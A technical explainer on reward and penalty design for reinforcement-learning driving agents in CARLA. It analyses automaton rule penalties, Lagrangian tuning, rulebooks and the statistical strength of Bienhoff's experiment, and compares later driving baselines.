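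### Why a large penalty can stop the car

All four terms of the CARLA reward measure changes, so a stationary car receives 0 reward at every step, and running out of time carries no penalty. A car that drives badly can receive less reward than one that never moves.

In a hypothetical example, a beginner covers 60 metres, commits 20 violations and ends in a collision, which carries a penalty of 30. A competent driver covers 200 metres with 5 violations and no collision. The table gives their undiscounted returns, leaving out the speed and lane terms.

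| Driver | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beginner | 28 | 10 | −10 | −170 |
| Competent | 199.5 | 195 | 190 | 150 |

The competent driver earns the most reward at every penalty size, so a large λ doesn't make standing still the best policy. But every agent starts as a beginner and improves in small steps. When λ exceeds 1.5, a beginner earns more by standing still than by driving, so the agent may learn to stand still before it learns to steer. It then gets almost no experience of turning and has little chance of discovering that competent driving earns more.

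The rule also determines whether stopping helps a car avoid violations. Strict Turn and Loose Turn apply only while the command is to turn left or right, so a car that stops before it receives such a command can't break either rule. Stopping doesn't help with Dithering, because its tokens depend only on the steering. A parked car can break that rule by swinging its wheel, and a moving car can keep it by driving straight.

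One of Bienhoff's agents ended up nearly motionless under Loose Turn with λ = 1, although a single training run isn't enough to show that the penalty caused this. An engineer can lower the risk of the car learning to stay still by starting with a small λ and raising it once the car completes routes. In the table, the beginner earns more than a stationary car at λ = 0.1, and the competent driver still does at λ = 10.

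### Penalty sweeps from 2020

Quint and colleagues tested a wide range of penalties on Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Their dithering rule forbids pushing any of the robot's six joints back and forth twice in a row. The agents with the rule also saw the automaton's state and received dense shaping. Each entry is an average per episode, followed by the reported spread.

| Penalty size | Reward | Violations |
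|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,555 ± 27 | 82.8 ± 6.3 |
| 0 | 1,459 ± 32 | 80.6 ± 5.7 |
| 1 | 2,055 ± 452 | 73.1 ± 13.4 |
| 10 | 2,524 ± 437 | 62.3 ± 11.3 |
| 100 | 1,495 ± 165 | 43.3 ± 10.2 |
| 1,000 | 639 ± 30 | 16.7 ± 6.7 |

The reward column must exclude the penalties, since 17 violations at 1,000 each would subtract about 17,000. As the penalty rose to 10, the robot earned more reward and broke the rule less often. Above 10, violations kept falling, but so did the reward. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 removed 19 violations and lowered the reward by 1,029, or about 54 per violation avoided. Even with the largest penalty, the robot still broke the rule 17 times per episode.

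Environment reward rose from 1,459 to 2,524 with the penalty, even though the penalty only takes reward away. No penalty could raise the reward if training already found the best policy, so the increase shows that the agents without a penalty had learned a poor gait. A joint that reverses its force at every step wastes effort, and discouraging this may have steered exploration towards better gaits. The penalty itself probably caused the gain, because agents with a penalty of 0 saw the same automaton state and did no better than agents without the rule. The large spread at penalties of 1 and 10 suggests that only some training runs found a much better gait. A stronger learning algorithm might find it without the penalty, which would then bring no benefit.

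A second robot, the jointed arm Reacher, had to keep the summed force of its movements over three steps below a threshold. Its rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better. Without the rule, Reacher had 0.61 violations per episode and a reward of −6.55. A penalty of 10 eliminated the violations and improved the reward to −5.28. Larger penalties could not reduce violations further, and the reward fell to −8.36 at 100 and −13.44 at 1,000.

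Under a variant of this rule whose threshold depends on the distance to the goal, the trained arm committed no violations at any penalty size, even zero. Its reward still fell from −4.75 at a penalty of 100 to −11.40 at 1,000. Penalties and shaping terms from early in training may have had a lasting effect on what the arm learned, so the absence of violations after training doesn't show that a penalty was harmless.

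In the Atari games, the penalties were far smaller, from 0.001 to 0.01. The largest penalty gave the fewest violations in four of the eight combinations of game and rule in Quint and colleagues' table (both Seaquest rules and two of the three Space Invaders rules), although they report that it was generally best for minimizing violations. In Breakout, 0.001 or 0.0025 gave the fewest violations. The largest penalty never gave the highest reward. The next table shows four of the eight combinations, with the penalty in brackets.

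| Game and rule | Without the rule: score; violations per 100 steps | Fewest violations | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, actuation | 272; 13.59 | 297; 0.45 (0.001) | 297; 0.45 (0.001) |
| Seaquest, actuation | 2,250; 9.74 | 1,859; 2.71 (0.01) | 2,340; 4.43 (0.0025) |
| Seaquest, dithering | 2,250; 1.61 | 1,609; 0.08 (0.01) | 1,998; 1.58 (0.001) |
| Space Invaders, dithering | 605; 0.53 | 595; 0.00 (0.01) | 640; 0.17 (0.001) |

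Some of these settings also differ in whether they used dense shaping, and most of the Seaquest scores vary by more than 400 points between runs, so the table is only a rough guide to the effect of penalty size. Quint and colleagues argue that strict penalties lowered scores because the games ended sooner, not because the agents played worse from step to step. That fits Breakout and Space Invaders, where the reward per step held steady or rose. But the Seaquest agents did play worse, since their reward per step fell from 0.96 to about 0.75.

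The best penalty also depends on the learning algorithm. In earlier experiments, Quint and colleagues found that the best penalty was much smaller with prioritized replay, which reuses the most surprising past experiences more often. An engineer therefore can't copy λ from another project, and Bienhoff advises testing several values for each rule. Powers of ten are a sensible first set, since the best values in these experiments range from thousandths to tens.

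### Setting a limit and letting the program adjust λ

A limit on violations is often easier to choose than a penalty. An engineer may not know what a swerve is worth in metres but can decide that 25 violations per episode are acceptable. The constrained problem is then to maximize the expected return J_r while keeping the expected cost J_c, here the number of violations, at or below a limit d. Constrained optimization turns these two requirements into one expression, the Lagrangian:

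L = J_r − λ(J_c − d)

In this expression λ is called the Lagrange multiplier. The agent changes its policy to increase L, while the program changes λ to decrease it. The standard update after each batch of episodes is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

where η is a small learning rate. The penalty grows while the agent exceeds the limit, shrinks while the agent is below it, and never becomes negative. Suppose d is 25, η is 0.05 and λ starts at 0. The violation counts below are invented to show how the rule behaves when the agent needs time to adapt.

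| Batch | Violations per episode | Above or below limit | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | +60 | +3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 53 | +28 | +1.40 | 4.40 |
| 3 | 34 | +9 | +0.45 | 4.85 |
| 4 | 24 | −1 | −0.05 | 4.80 |
| 5 | 19 | −6 | −0.30 | 4.50 |
| 6 | 17 | −8 | −0.40 | 4.10 |

By batch 4 the agent meets the limit, but λ is still close to its peak because it has accumulated the excess from earlier batches. The agent is therefore more cautious than necessary until λ falls. A smaller η reduces this overshoot but lets the agent break the rule for longer at the start. If λ settles at a positive value, that value is roughly how much more return the agent could get per episode if the limit allowed one more violation.

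Choosing the limit takes as much care as choosing the penalty. The limit applies to the average number of violations per episode, so 250 violations in one episode and none in the next nine would satisfy a limit of 25. A car can also reduce its violations by crashing early, because a short episode leaves less time for them. A limit per kilometre or per 100 steps avoids rewarding short episodes. With a limit of 0, the difference J_c − d can never be negative, so λ can rise but never fall. For rules that allow no violations, Quint and colleagues block actions instead.

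An agent can still stop pursuing its task when λ is adjusted automatically. Quint and colleagues used this method in Safety Gym, and in several environments their Car agents earned almost no reward compared with unconstrained agents.

### Ranking safety above progress

Sometimes a car has good reason to break a rule. German law generally forbids crossing a solid line, but it makes an exception when something blocks the lane. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin et al., 2024) trains agents in CARLA to handle this situation using a rulebook, a set of rules ordered by priority. Avoiding collisions ranks first, and staying in the lane and staying on the road share second place. All three rules have a coefficient of 1 in normal driving, but near an obstacle the coefficient of the two lower rules drops to 0.1.

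The lane penalty grows with the distance the car travels. If the rule's separate scaling factor is 1, passing an obstacle with 20 metres in the oncoming lane brings a penalty of 20 at full weight and 2 at reduced weight. An agent that reaches its target position in the correct lane receives a reward of 60, so the total for a successful pass is 40 or 58. A stationary car gets 0, because the penalty for driving too slowly is also multiplied by the distance travelled. Passing is therefore better than staying still even at full weight. The reduced weight mainly helps an agent early in training, because the penalty for a failed attempt is 2 instead of 20.

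This rulebook is still a weighted sum, so many small violations can outweigh a serious one. Before scaling, the penalty for a collision is 1, no more than the penalty for ten metres outside the lane near an obstacle. The scaling factors have to make collisions count for more, so the engineer still has to choose penalty sizes.

Bogdoll and colleagues compared agents with and without the rulebook, and with and without a planner that turns each action into a whole trajectory. The rulebook alone had no clear influence. The planner greatly improved the results of DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that builds an internal model of its environment, and adding the rulebook improved them further. In most of the remaining failures, the car returned to its own lane too early. The program received a signal from the simulator when an obstacle was near, whereas a real car would need to detect obstacles itself.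 The same idea could help with Dithering, where the program could lower λ when a pedestrian is close so that a necessary swerve is penalized less.

Talamini and colleagues studied penalties for traffic violations in *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning* (2020). On a simple road graph, drivers trained with the rules gave up some efficiency to comply. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that this earlier work covered only lateral motion and had no structured way of building rules into the reward.

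Multiplying scores instead of adding them makes the ranking stricter. Suppose safety, progress and comfort each have a score from 0 to 1, and the total is

safety + safety × progress + safety × progress × comfort

A safe car that is halfway along its route with a comfort score of 0.8 gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. If its safety score drops to 0, the total is 0, however smooth the ride. Comfort counts for little at the start of a route. When the car has covered 5% of the distance, perfect comfort adds only 0.05, so a rule such as Dithering would have almost no effect there. Using this total as a potential function can speed up learning but can't change which policy is best, so the underlying reward must also contain the ranking.

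Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, gave progress a high rank on purpose. Rulebooks often put it last, but they warn that an agent whose reward gives progress the lowest weight may learn to remain stationary. They scale most terms to a range of 0 to 1 per step and then weight them:

- Progress and the risk from nearby vehicles and obstacles each have a weight of 1.
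- Driving style, meaning speed and lane position, has a weight of 0.25.
- Comfort has a weight of 0.0625.
- Breaking a traffic rule costs 1.

When an episode ends, a single terminal reward replaces all of these. The reward for reaching the goal is 25 or 50, depending on how well the car is centred. The reward is −50 for leaving the road and between −25 and −50 for a collision, depending on speed.

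The risk term penalises the agent for danger before a crash happens. One part depends only on the gap between vehicles. For a car directly behind another, this penalty is 1 at contact, 0.79 at one metre, 0.06 at two metres and practically 0 at three, and is then multiplied by a weight of 0.5. The other part depends on how the vehicles are moving. For a stationary obstacle, it uses the distance the car would need to stop if it first accelerated for 0.3 seconds and then braked gently, which is 5.7 metres at 4 m/s.

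Abouelazm and colleagues tested the agents in CARLA at intersections without traffic lights. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum. The table gives percentages of episodes.

| Traffic density | Success, without risk term | Success, with | Collision, without | Collision, with | Off-road, without | Off-road, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 73.1 | 35.5 | 19.6 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
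| 0.75 | 45.5 | 60.6 | 53.9 | 30.5 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| 1.0 | 36.3 | 48.4 | 62.7 | 38.8 | 0.0 | 12.8 |

The paper's abstract reports a 21% average reduction in collisions, which matches the average drop of 21 percentage points in the table. Relative to the collision rate of the agents without the risk term, the reduction is about 42%. But some runs that would have ended in a collision ended with the car leaving the road instead. Collisions and road departures together fell by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The agents with the risk term never ran out of time, so the extra penalties did not make them stand still.

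### Checking whether a crash pays

Abouelazm and colleagues motivate their design with a failure that Knox and co-authors identified in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023). When an obstacle blocks the car's path, a human driver would wait as long as necessary. But if the reward function penalizes every step without progress, the agent may earn a higher total reward by driving into the obstacle and ending the episode.

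An engineer can check for this before training. Suppose the penalty is w for each step of waiting and C for a collision. Without discounting, the total penalty for waiting becomes larger than the penalty for crashing after C/w steps. With w = 0.1 and C = 20, that is 200 steps, or 20 seconds. With discounting, the total penalty for waiting is at most w/(1 − γ), however long the wait. For γ = 0.99 this limit is 10, which is less than C, so the agent should wait. For γ = 0.997, the value that Bogdoll and colleagues used in training, the limit is about 33, and the penalty for waiting more than about 305 steps is larger than the penalty for crashing.

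The reward that Abouelazm and colleagues designed passes this check only under certain conditions. A stationary car loses 0.125 per step because it is not driving at the desired speed. The mildest collision carries a penalty of 25, as much as 200 steps of waiting without discounting. If an episode could last indefinitely, waiting would lose less reward than colliding only for γ below 0.995. They also end episodes at a time limit without a penalty, which helps by limiting how much reward a waiting car can lose.

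Bienhoff's reward does not penalize standing still, so on its own it gives the agent no reason to crash rather than wait. An automaton penalty can change that. Suppose a car waiting behind an obstacle keeps moving its steering wheel and violates Dithering on 5% of steps. With γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties for waiting forever total 5 at λ = 1 and 50 at λ = 10. If the penalty for a collision is 30, the agent with λ = 10 gets a higher return by crashing, unless it learns to hold the wheel still.

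The penalty must also be small enough to allow emergency corrections. Under Strict Turn, a car that has turned left too tightly has to steer right to miss the kerb. Suppose hitting the kerb would reduce the reward by 30 and forfeit a future return of 45, for a total loss of 75. If the correction takes five steps, it is worth making as long as λ is below 15. If it takes ten, the limit drops to 7.5, and an agent with λ = 10 does better by hitting the kerb.

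The size of the penalty also determines the crash risk at which driving is worth no more than standing still. If arriving earns 50, crashing loses 50 and standing still earns 0, driving has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a crash is below 50%. Few passengers would accept a threshold that high. Raising the penalty to 4,950 lowers the threshold to 1%, but a penalty that large and rare makes the reward extremely variable. This problem led Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues to enforce safety outside the reward.

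## Testing the trained driver in simulation

In Bienhoff's CARLA experiment, agents trained with a rule crashed slightly less often than those trained without one, ran out of time more often, and reached their destination about as often. A few settings look much better than the rest, but the experiment compared 60 results with a baseline of only ten agents, and luck could explain most of the differences between settings. A stronger test would count rule violations, retrain the chosen setting with new random seeds, and start from one of the much better drivers that existed by 2026.

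### The experiment

Bienhoff combined three rules with five penalty sizes, each with and without the automaton's state, for a total of 30 settings. The ten agents in each setting differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and its random choices. Ten baseline agents brought the total to 310 agents and 620 million training steps, or almost two years of driving at ten frames per second. Testing at 1 million and 2 million steps gave two results per setting, or 60 in all.

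All the agents used A2C and a single forward-facing camera. The program shrank each image from 800 × 600 pixels to 84 × 84, so a pedestrian 20 metres away is less than one pixel wide.

The tests covered 100 driving scenarios and six weather conditions, two of which did not appear in training. At 2 million steps, the baseline agents succeeded in 26.8% of episodes, timed out in 15.7% and collided in 57.5%.

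Bienhoff considers this baseline sound because the reinforcement learning agent of Dosovitskiy and colleagues had a success rate of 26.5% after 10 million training steps. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because a car in the 2017 tests could hit something, drive on and still succeed, whereas Bienhoff ended the episode at the first collision.

The table shows the settings with the lowest and highest collision rates for each rule. All results are percentages of episodes.

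| Steps | Rule | Penalty size and observation | Success | Timeout | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | None (baseline) | n/a | 26.1 | 17.1 | 56.8 |
| 1 million | Strict Turn, best | λ = 1, with state | 26.9 | 27.1 | 46.0 |
| 1 million | Strict Turn, worst | λ = 0.1, without | 27.0 | 12.4 | 60.6 |
| 1 million | Loose Turn, best | λ = 10, with state | 26.2 | 21.1 | 52.7 |
| 1 million | Loose Turn, worst | λ = 1, without | 27.1 | 11.5 | 61.4 |
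| 1 million | Dithering, best | λ = 1, without | 27.1 | 20.6 | 52.4 |
| 1 million | Dithering, worst | λ = 10, without | 27.1 | 14.2 | 58.7 |
| 2 million | None (baseline) | n/a | 26.8 | 15.7 | 57.5 |
| 2 million | Strict Turn, best | λ = 10, without | 25.5 | 30.1 | 44.4 |
| 2 million | Strict Turn, worst | λ = 0.1, with state | 26.5 | 15.7 | 57.8 |
| 2 million | Loose Turn, best | λ = 10, with state | 26.1 | 23.5 | 50.5 |
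| 2 million | Loose Turn, worst | λ = 1, with state | 26.7 | 15.9 | 57.4 |
| 2 million | Dithering, best | λ = 2, with state | 26.7 | 20.0 | 53.3 |
| 2 million | Dithering, worst | λ = 1, without | 27.0 | 15.8 | 57.2 |

Strict Turn had the largest average effect. Across its ten settings at 2 million steps, the collision rate averaged 4.6 percentage points below the baseline, compared with 3.5 for Loose Turn and 2.2 for Dithering. Nine of Dithering's 20 results fall short of a 2-point reduction, and two of those are worse than the baseline, although Bienhoff describes it as giving a 2–3 point reduction with few exceptions.

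### Where the avoided collisions went

Halfway through training, Strict Turn with λ = 1 and the automaton's state lowered the collision rate by 10.8 points. Timeouts rose by 10.0 points and successes by only 0.8, so nearly all the avoided collisions became timeouts. The same happened in the best setting at the end of training, where collisions fell by 13.1 points, timeouts rose by 14.4 and successes fell by 1.3.

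A timeout is much better than a crash, and Bienhoff makes this point. But a car that times out still hasn't made the trip.

The success rates are also strangely uniform. In nine of the 30 settings at 1 million steps, the average is 27.0% with a reported spread of 0.0, so all 90 agents in those settings had the same success rate. If each agent had a 27% chance of success on any route, its results over 100 test episodes would vary by about 4 points from one test to the next. Nearly every agent could probably complete the same easy routes and none of the others.

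A quarter of the routes in the 2017 benchmark run straight ahead on empty roads, so an agent that had learned little more than to drive straight would succeed about 25% of the time. The trained agents may have learned little more than that, but this is a guess because Bienhoff doesn't report success by type of route. If it is right, the turning rules didn't teach the agents to complete turns and mainly changed whether a failed trip ended in a crash or a timeout.

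Agents can also have fewer collisions per episode because they drive less. The best Strict Turn setting at 1 million steps had 19% fewer collisions than the baseline. If its agents also covered 19% less distance, they crashed just as often per kilometre. The thesis reports neither distance nor average speed.

### The agent that hardly drove

The collision rate alone can be misleading. The agent trained under Loose Turn, with λ = 1 and the automaton's state, was nearly motionless. At 1 million steps, it collided in only 4% of its episodes but succeeded in only 2%.

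This agent also distorts the average for its setting. The other nine agents average 59.3%, which is worse than the baseline, but including this one lowers the average to 53.8%, which is 3 points better than the baseline.

The agent seems to have started driving again by 2 million steps. The average success rate in this setting was then 26.7%, with a spread of 1.0, and a single agent still at 2% would have pulled it below 25%.

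Researchers still run into this problem. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained CARLA drivers with a popular reward that adds separate terms for speed, position and direction. When they quadrupled the data in each update, the agents ended up not driving on many routes, because a stationary car still earned the rewards for position and direction. The average driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. Some of their agents also learned to wait at green lights, because a car earned reward for standing still at the next red one.

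### How strong the evidence is

The collision rate was below the baseline in 54 of the 60 results, equal to it in one and above it in five. This is weaker evidence than 60 independent comparisons would be, because all 30 results at each checkpoint share the same ten baseline agents. If those ten happened to crash more than usual, every rule would look better than it is.

At 2 million steps, the collision rates of the 10 baseline agents had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so their average has a standard error of 6.4/√10, or about 2 points. If the true baseline rate were 2 points lower, at 55.5%, 21 of the 30 results at that checkpoint would be below it, instead of 29.

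The abstract of Bienhoff's thesis claims a "significant decrease in collisions", but the thesis contains no significance tests. The published averages and spreads are enough to calculate one. Welch's t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error and allows the two groups to have different spreads:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a group's average collision rate, s is its spread and n is the number of agents in it. For Strict Turn with λ = 1 and the automaton's state at 1 million steps, t = (56.8 − 46.0) / √(1.7²/10 + 10.3²/10) = 10.8/3.3, or about 3.3. If the rule had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 0.9% of the time (p = 0.009).

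That would be convincing if Bienhoff had chosen this setting in advance, but it stands out only because it did well among 60 results. If none of the rules had any effect, 60 tests would produce on average 60 × 0.009 ≈ 0.5 results at least this extreme. The last column of the table gives this expected number for five of the strongest results.

| Setting | Drop in collisions (points) | t | p | Expected by chance in 60 tests |
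|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Turn, λ = 1, with state, 1 million | 10.8 | 3.3 | 0.009 | 0.5 |
| Strict Turn, λ = 2, without, 2 million | 8.6 | 3.2 | 0.005 | 0.3 |
| Loose Turn, λ = 10, with state, 2 million | 7.0 | 2.9 | 0.012 | 0.7 |
| Strict Turn, λ = 10, without, 2 million | 13.1 | 2.8 | 0.015 | 0.9 |
| Dithering, λ = 2, with state, 2 million | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.11 | 6 |

A common standard is to accept a result only if the last column is below 0.05. None of the 60 results meets it.

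Choosing the best result also exaggerates the effect. The average collision rate over all 60 results is 54.5%. Even if every setting had this true rate, variation between agents would put the best of the 60 results at around 48%. An engineer who retrained with that setting would probably get about 54%.

A setting's rank halfway through training barely predicted its rank at the end. Across all 30 settings, the correlation between the tests at 1 million and 2 million steps was only about 0.1, although both tested the same agents. Strict Turn with λ = 1 and the automaton's state rose from 46.0% in the first test to 54.0% in the second, while Dithering with λ = 1 and no state went from the best Dithering setting to the worst.

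Averaging all 30 settings avoids the problem of singling out the best one. At 1 million steps, the agents with rules had a collision rate 1.9 points below the baseline (t = 2.5, p = 0.02). At 2 million, the gap was 3.4 points, but the evidence is weaker because the baseline agents varied so much by then (t = 1.7, p = 0.13). The most reasonable reading is that penalizing these kinds of steering probably reduced the collision rate by a few points, but that the experiment can't identify the best rule or penalty size.

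Even if the reduction in collisions is real, it doesn't show that fewer violations caused it, because Bienhoff doesn't report violation counts. The penalties may have made the agents drive more slowly or stop more often, which would also make some episodes end in timeouts instead of collisions.

### What to measure

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), covers about 100 CARLA papers. The most common measures are success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that never moves therefore scores 0, even though it commits no infractions.

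But the score can hide differences that matter for safety. Suppose a collision multiplies the score by 0.6. A car that completes its route after hitting another vehicle scores 100 × 0.6 = 60, and so does a car that drives perfectly for 60% of the route and then stops.

The results in *PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) show why it helps to report a driver's parts separately. They trained a driver whose learned policy chooses an acceleration and a sideways position, which a planner turns into a smooth path. They then tested it on 76 routes, with and without a hand-written emergency braking rule added after training.

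| Measure | Without braking rule | With braking rule |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 80 | 81 |
| Success rate | 67% | 70% |
| Route completion | 99% | 93% |
| Collisions with vehicles per km | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Red-light violations per km | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Times stuck per km | 0.04 | 0.26 |

The rule barely changed the driving score. It more than halved collisions with vehicles, but it doubled red-light violations and left the car stuck more than six times as often. Route completion also fell, which Lim and colleagues attribute to overly cautious driving.

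Comfort needs its own measure too, especially for a rule like Dithering. *BLUE* (2026) reports that Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, rates the smoothness of the car's path separately from its driving score. A driver's path can get smoother while its driving score falls, or the reverse.

### A protocol for testing a rule

An engineer who wants to know whether an automaton makes a car safer could proceed as follows:

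1. Decide before training which measure and which checkpoint will count.
2. Run the automaton beside every agent in every test, including the baseline agents, and count violations per kilometre. For the baseline, the automaton only counts and doesn't affect the reward.
3. Report violations, collisions, timeouts, distance and average speed separately, with the result of every agent.
4. Compare penalty sizes in a first round with a few agents each, and choose one.
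5. Train new agents with new seeds for the chosen penalty and for the baseline, and leave the first-round agents out of the final comparison.
6. Train a control group with a similar penalty but no automaton.
7. Test all groups in towns and weather that none of them trained in.

The number of agents needed in step 5 depends on the size of the effect. Collision rates in Bienhoff's settings typically vary by about 8 percentage points between agents. With that spread, the following group sizes give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level.

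| True difference in collision rate | Agents needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 |
| 5 points | 40 |
| 3 points | 110 |

Ten agents per setting are enough to detect only a very large effect. Bienhoff trained 310 agents, and the same computing time would have been enough for a first round of 190 agents and a final comparison of three groups of 40. Testing the same agents for longer can't replace training more of them, because much of the variation comes from training. Jaeger and colleagues ran most of their experiments with five seeds, tested each trained agent three times, and calculated the spread between seeds.

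The control group in step 6 shows whether the automaton's memory matters. Strict Turn doesn't need this control, because its automaton has no useful memory. For Loose Turn, the control group could receive a penalty at every wrong turn, in proportion to the turn's sharpness. For Dithering, a good model is the reward that Lim and colleagues use, which subtracts 0.1 whenever the steering command differs from the previous one by more than 0.01. Their agent observes its current steering. This reward needs only the last command, not an automaton. The engineer should scale the control group's penalty so that an untrained agent loses about the same total reward under both versions. Otherwise, a difference between the groups may come from the amount of punishment.

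Step 7 matters because drivers often fail when conditions change. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019) presents a driver that performed about as well as a leading rival in the weather it had trained in, but did much worse than that rival in new weather. The original CARLA benchmark reserves a second town for testing. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026), by Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, describes training in one CARLA town and testing in another. Fail2Drive, which *BLUE* uses, pairs 100 standard routes with 100 rare and difficult ones. New intersections are a particularly useful test of an automaton rule, because an agent might learn to avoid violations only at the intersections it trained on.

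### How much better the baselines have become

Bienhoff's baseline was weak for its time. In its training town on the original benchmark, the 2017 reinforcement learning agent succeeded on 89% of straight routes, 34% of routes with one turn, 14% of longer routes and 7% of longer routes with traffic. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021), published about six months after the thesis, reports 100% success on all four tasks in both the training and test towns.

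The training methods have also changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) as the dominant algorithms. SAC reuses past experience and rewards the agent for varying its actions.

Jaeger and colleagues used PPO with a much simpler reward than Bienhoff's. At each step, the car's reward is the percentage of the route it has just completed. Minor infractions such as speeding multiply this reward by a factor between 0 and 1, and a collision ends the episode. Their driver receives a map-like image of the exact positions of everything around it, which a real car would have to estimate. Its driving score rose from 31 to 64 when they increased training from 10 million to 300 million steps and used larger updates. PDM-Lite, a driver that follows hand-written rules and is told in advance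 which dangerous situation is coming, scored 73 on the same routes.

In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a driver that is closer to Bienhoff's because it relies on a single camera. It starts from a vision-language model trained to imitate expert driving. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the path and speed that this model proposes. On long routes, adding reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 0% to 25% and the driving score from 18.4 to 39.9.

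The table sets these drivers beside Bienhoff's baseline. The tests differ too much for a ranking.

| Driver | Input | Reinforcement learning steps | Test | Success | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bienhoff, baseline | One camera | 2 million | Routes like those of 2017 | 26.8% | n/a |
| Jaeger and colleagues | Exact positions | 300 million | longest6 v2, routes of 1–2 km | n/a | 64 |
| Lim and colleagues | Exact positions | Up to 10 million | NoCrash, dense traffic, Town 1 | 92% | 95 |
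| Lim and colleagues | Exact positions | Up to 10 million | NoCrash, dense traffic, Town 2 | 80% | 88 |
| Shi and colleagues | One camera | 100 million | Bench2Drive, routes of about 150 m | 69.5% | 86.8 |
| Shi and colleagues | One camera | 100 million | longest6 v2, routes of 1–2 km | 25% | 39.9 |

The last two rows show how much the choice of test affects the same driver's results. A car that completes 70% of 150-metre routes would complete ten in a row only about 3% of the time if the results were independent. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), whose own driver scores 86.97 on Bench2Drive, cautions that the benchmark's short routes, each with one dangerous situation, don't adequately test long-term planning.

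Results can also depend on the test software. Lim and colleagues ran the published driver from *CaRL* in an older version of CARLA, and it succeeded on only 48% of the NoCrash routes in Town 1 and 15% in Town 2. They also tested each driver at its best checkpoint, which inflates all of the results somewhat, much as choosing the best of Bienhoff's settings does.

Bienhoff asks whether a stronger baseline would make the constraints unnecessary. No experiment with automaton penalties shows whether it would, but tests of the braking rule provide limited evidence. Lim and colleagues added the rule both to their own driver and to Roach, an older and weaker driver.

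| Test | Roach: success without and with rule | Gain (points) | PlanRL: success without and with rule | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 mixed routes | 59% → 68% | 9 | 67% → 70% | 3 |
| NoCrash, Town 1 | 73% → 88% | 15 | 92% → 95% | 3 |
| NoCrash, Town 2 | 65% → 77% | 12 | 80% → 84% | 4 |

The rule helped the weaker driver three to five times as much. The comparison is only suggestive, because the results are averages over three seeds and the rule acts directly on the brakes instead of through the reward. Still, the same pattern is likely for Strict Turn, because a driver that already completes nearly all its turns rarely steers the wrong way, which leaves few violations to penalize.

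A small benefit is also harder to measure when the driver is already good. If the driver has 0.31 collisions per kilometre, an engineer would need to test each version for about 1,300 km to have an 80% chance of detecting a 19% reduction, even if results did not vary between training runs.

Other rules may help a modern driver more. On Bench2Drive's traffic-sign routes, the driver from *CLEAR* succeeds 69.8% of the time, compared with 82.5% for SimLingo, the imitation-trained driver whose design it builds on. Its smoothness score is also lower, at 25.7 compared with 33.7. A driver like this still has errors of both kinds to fix, so an experiment could use it to test a stop-sign automaton or a corrected Dithering rule. This would be easy to set up with the reward from *CaRL*, where a violation could multiply the progress earned on that step by, say, 0.5. The penalty could never exceed the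 reward for driving, so a driver early in training would have no reason to stop the car to avoid it.
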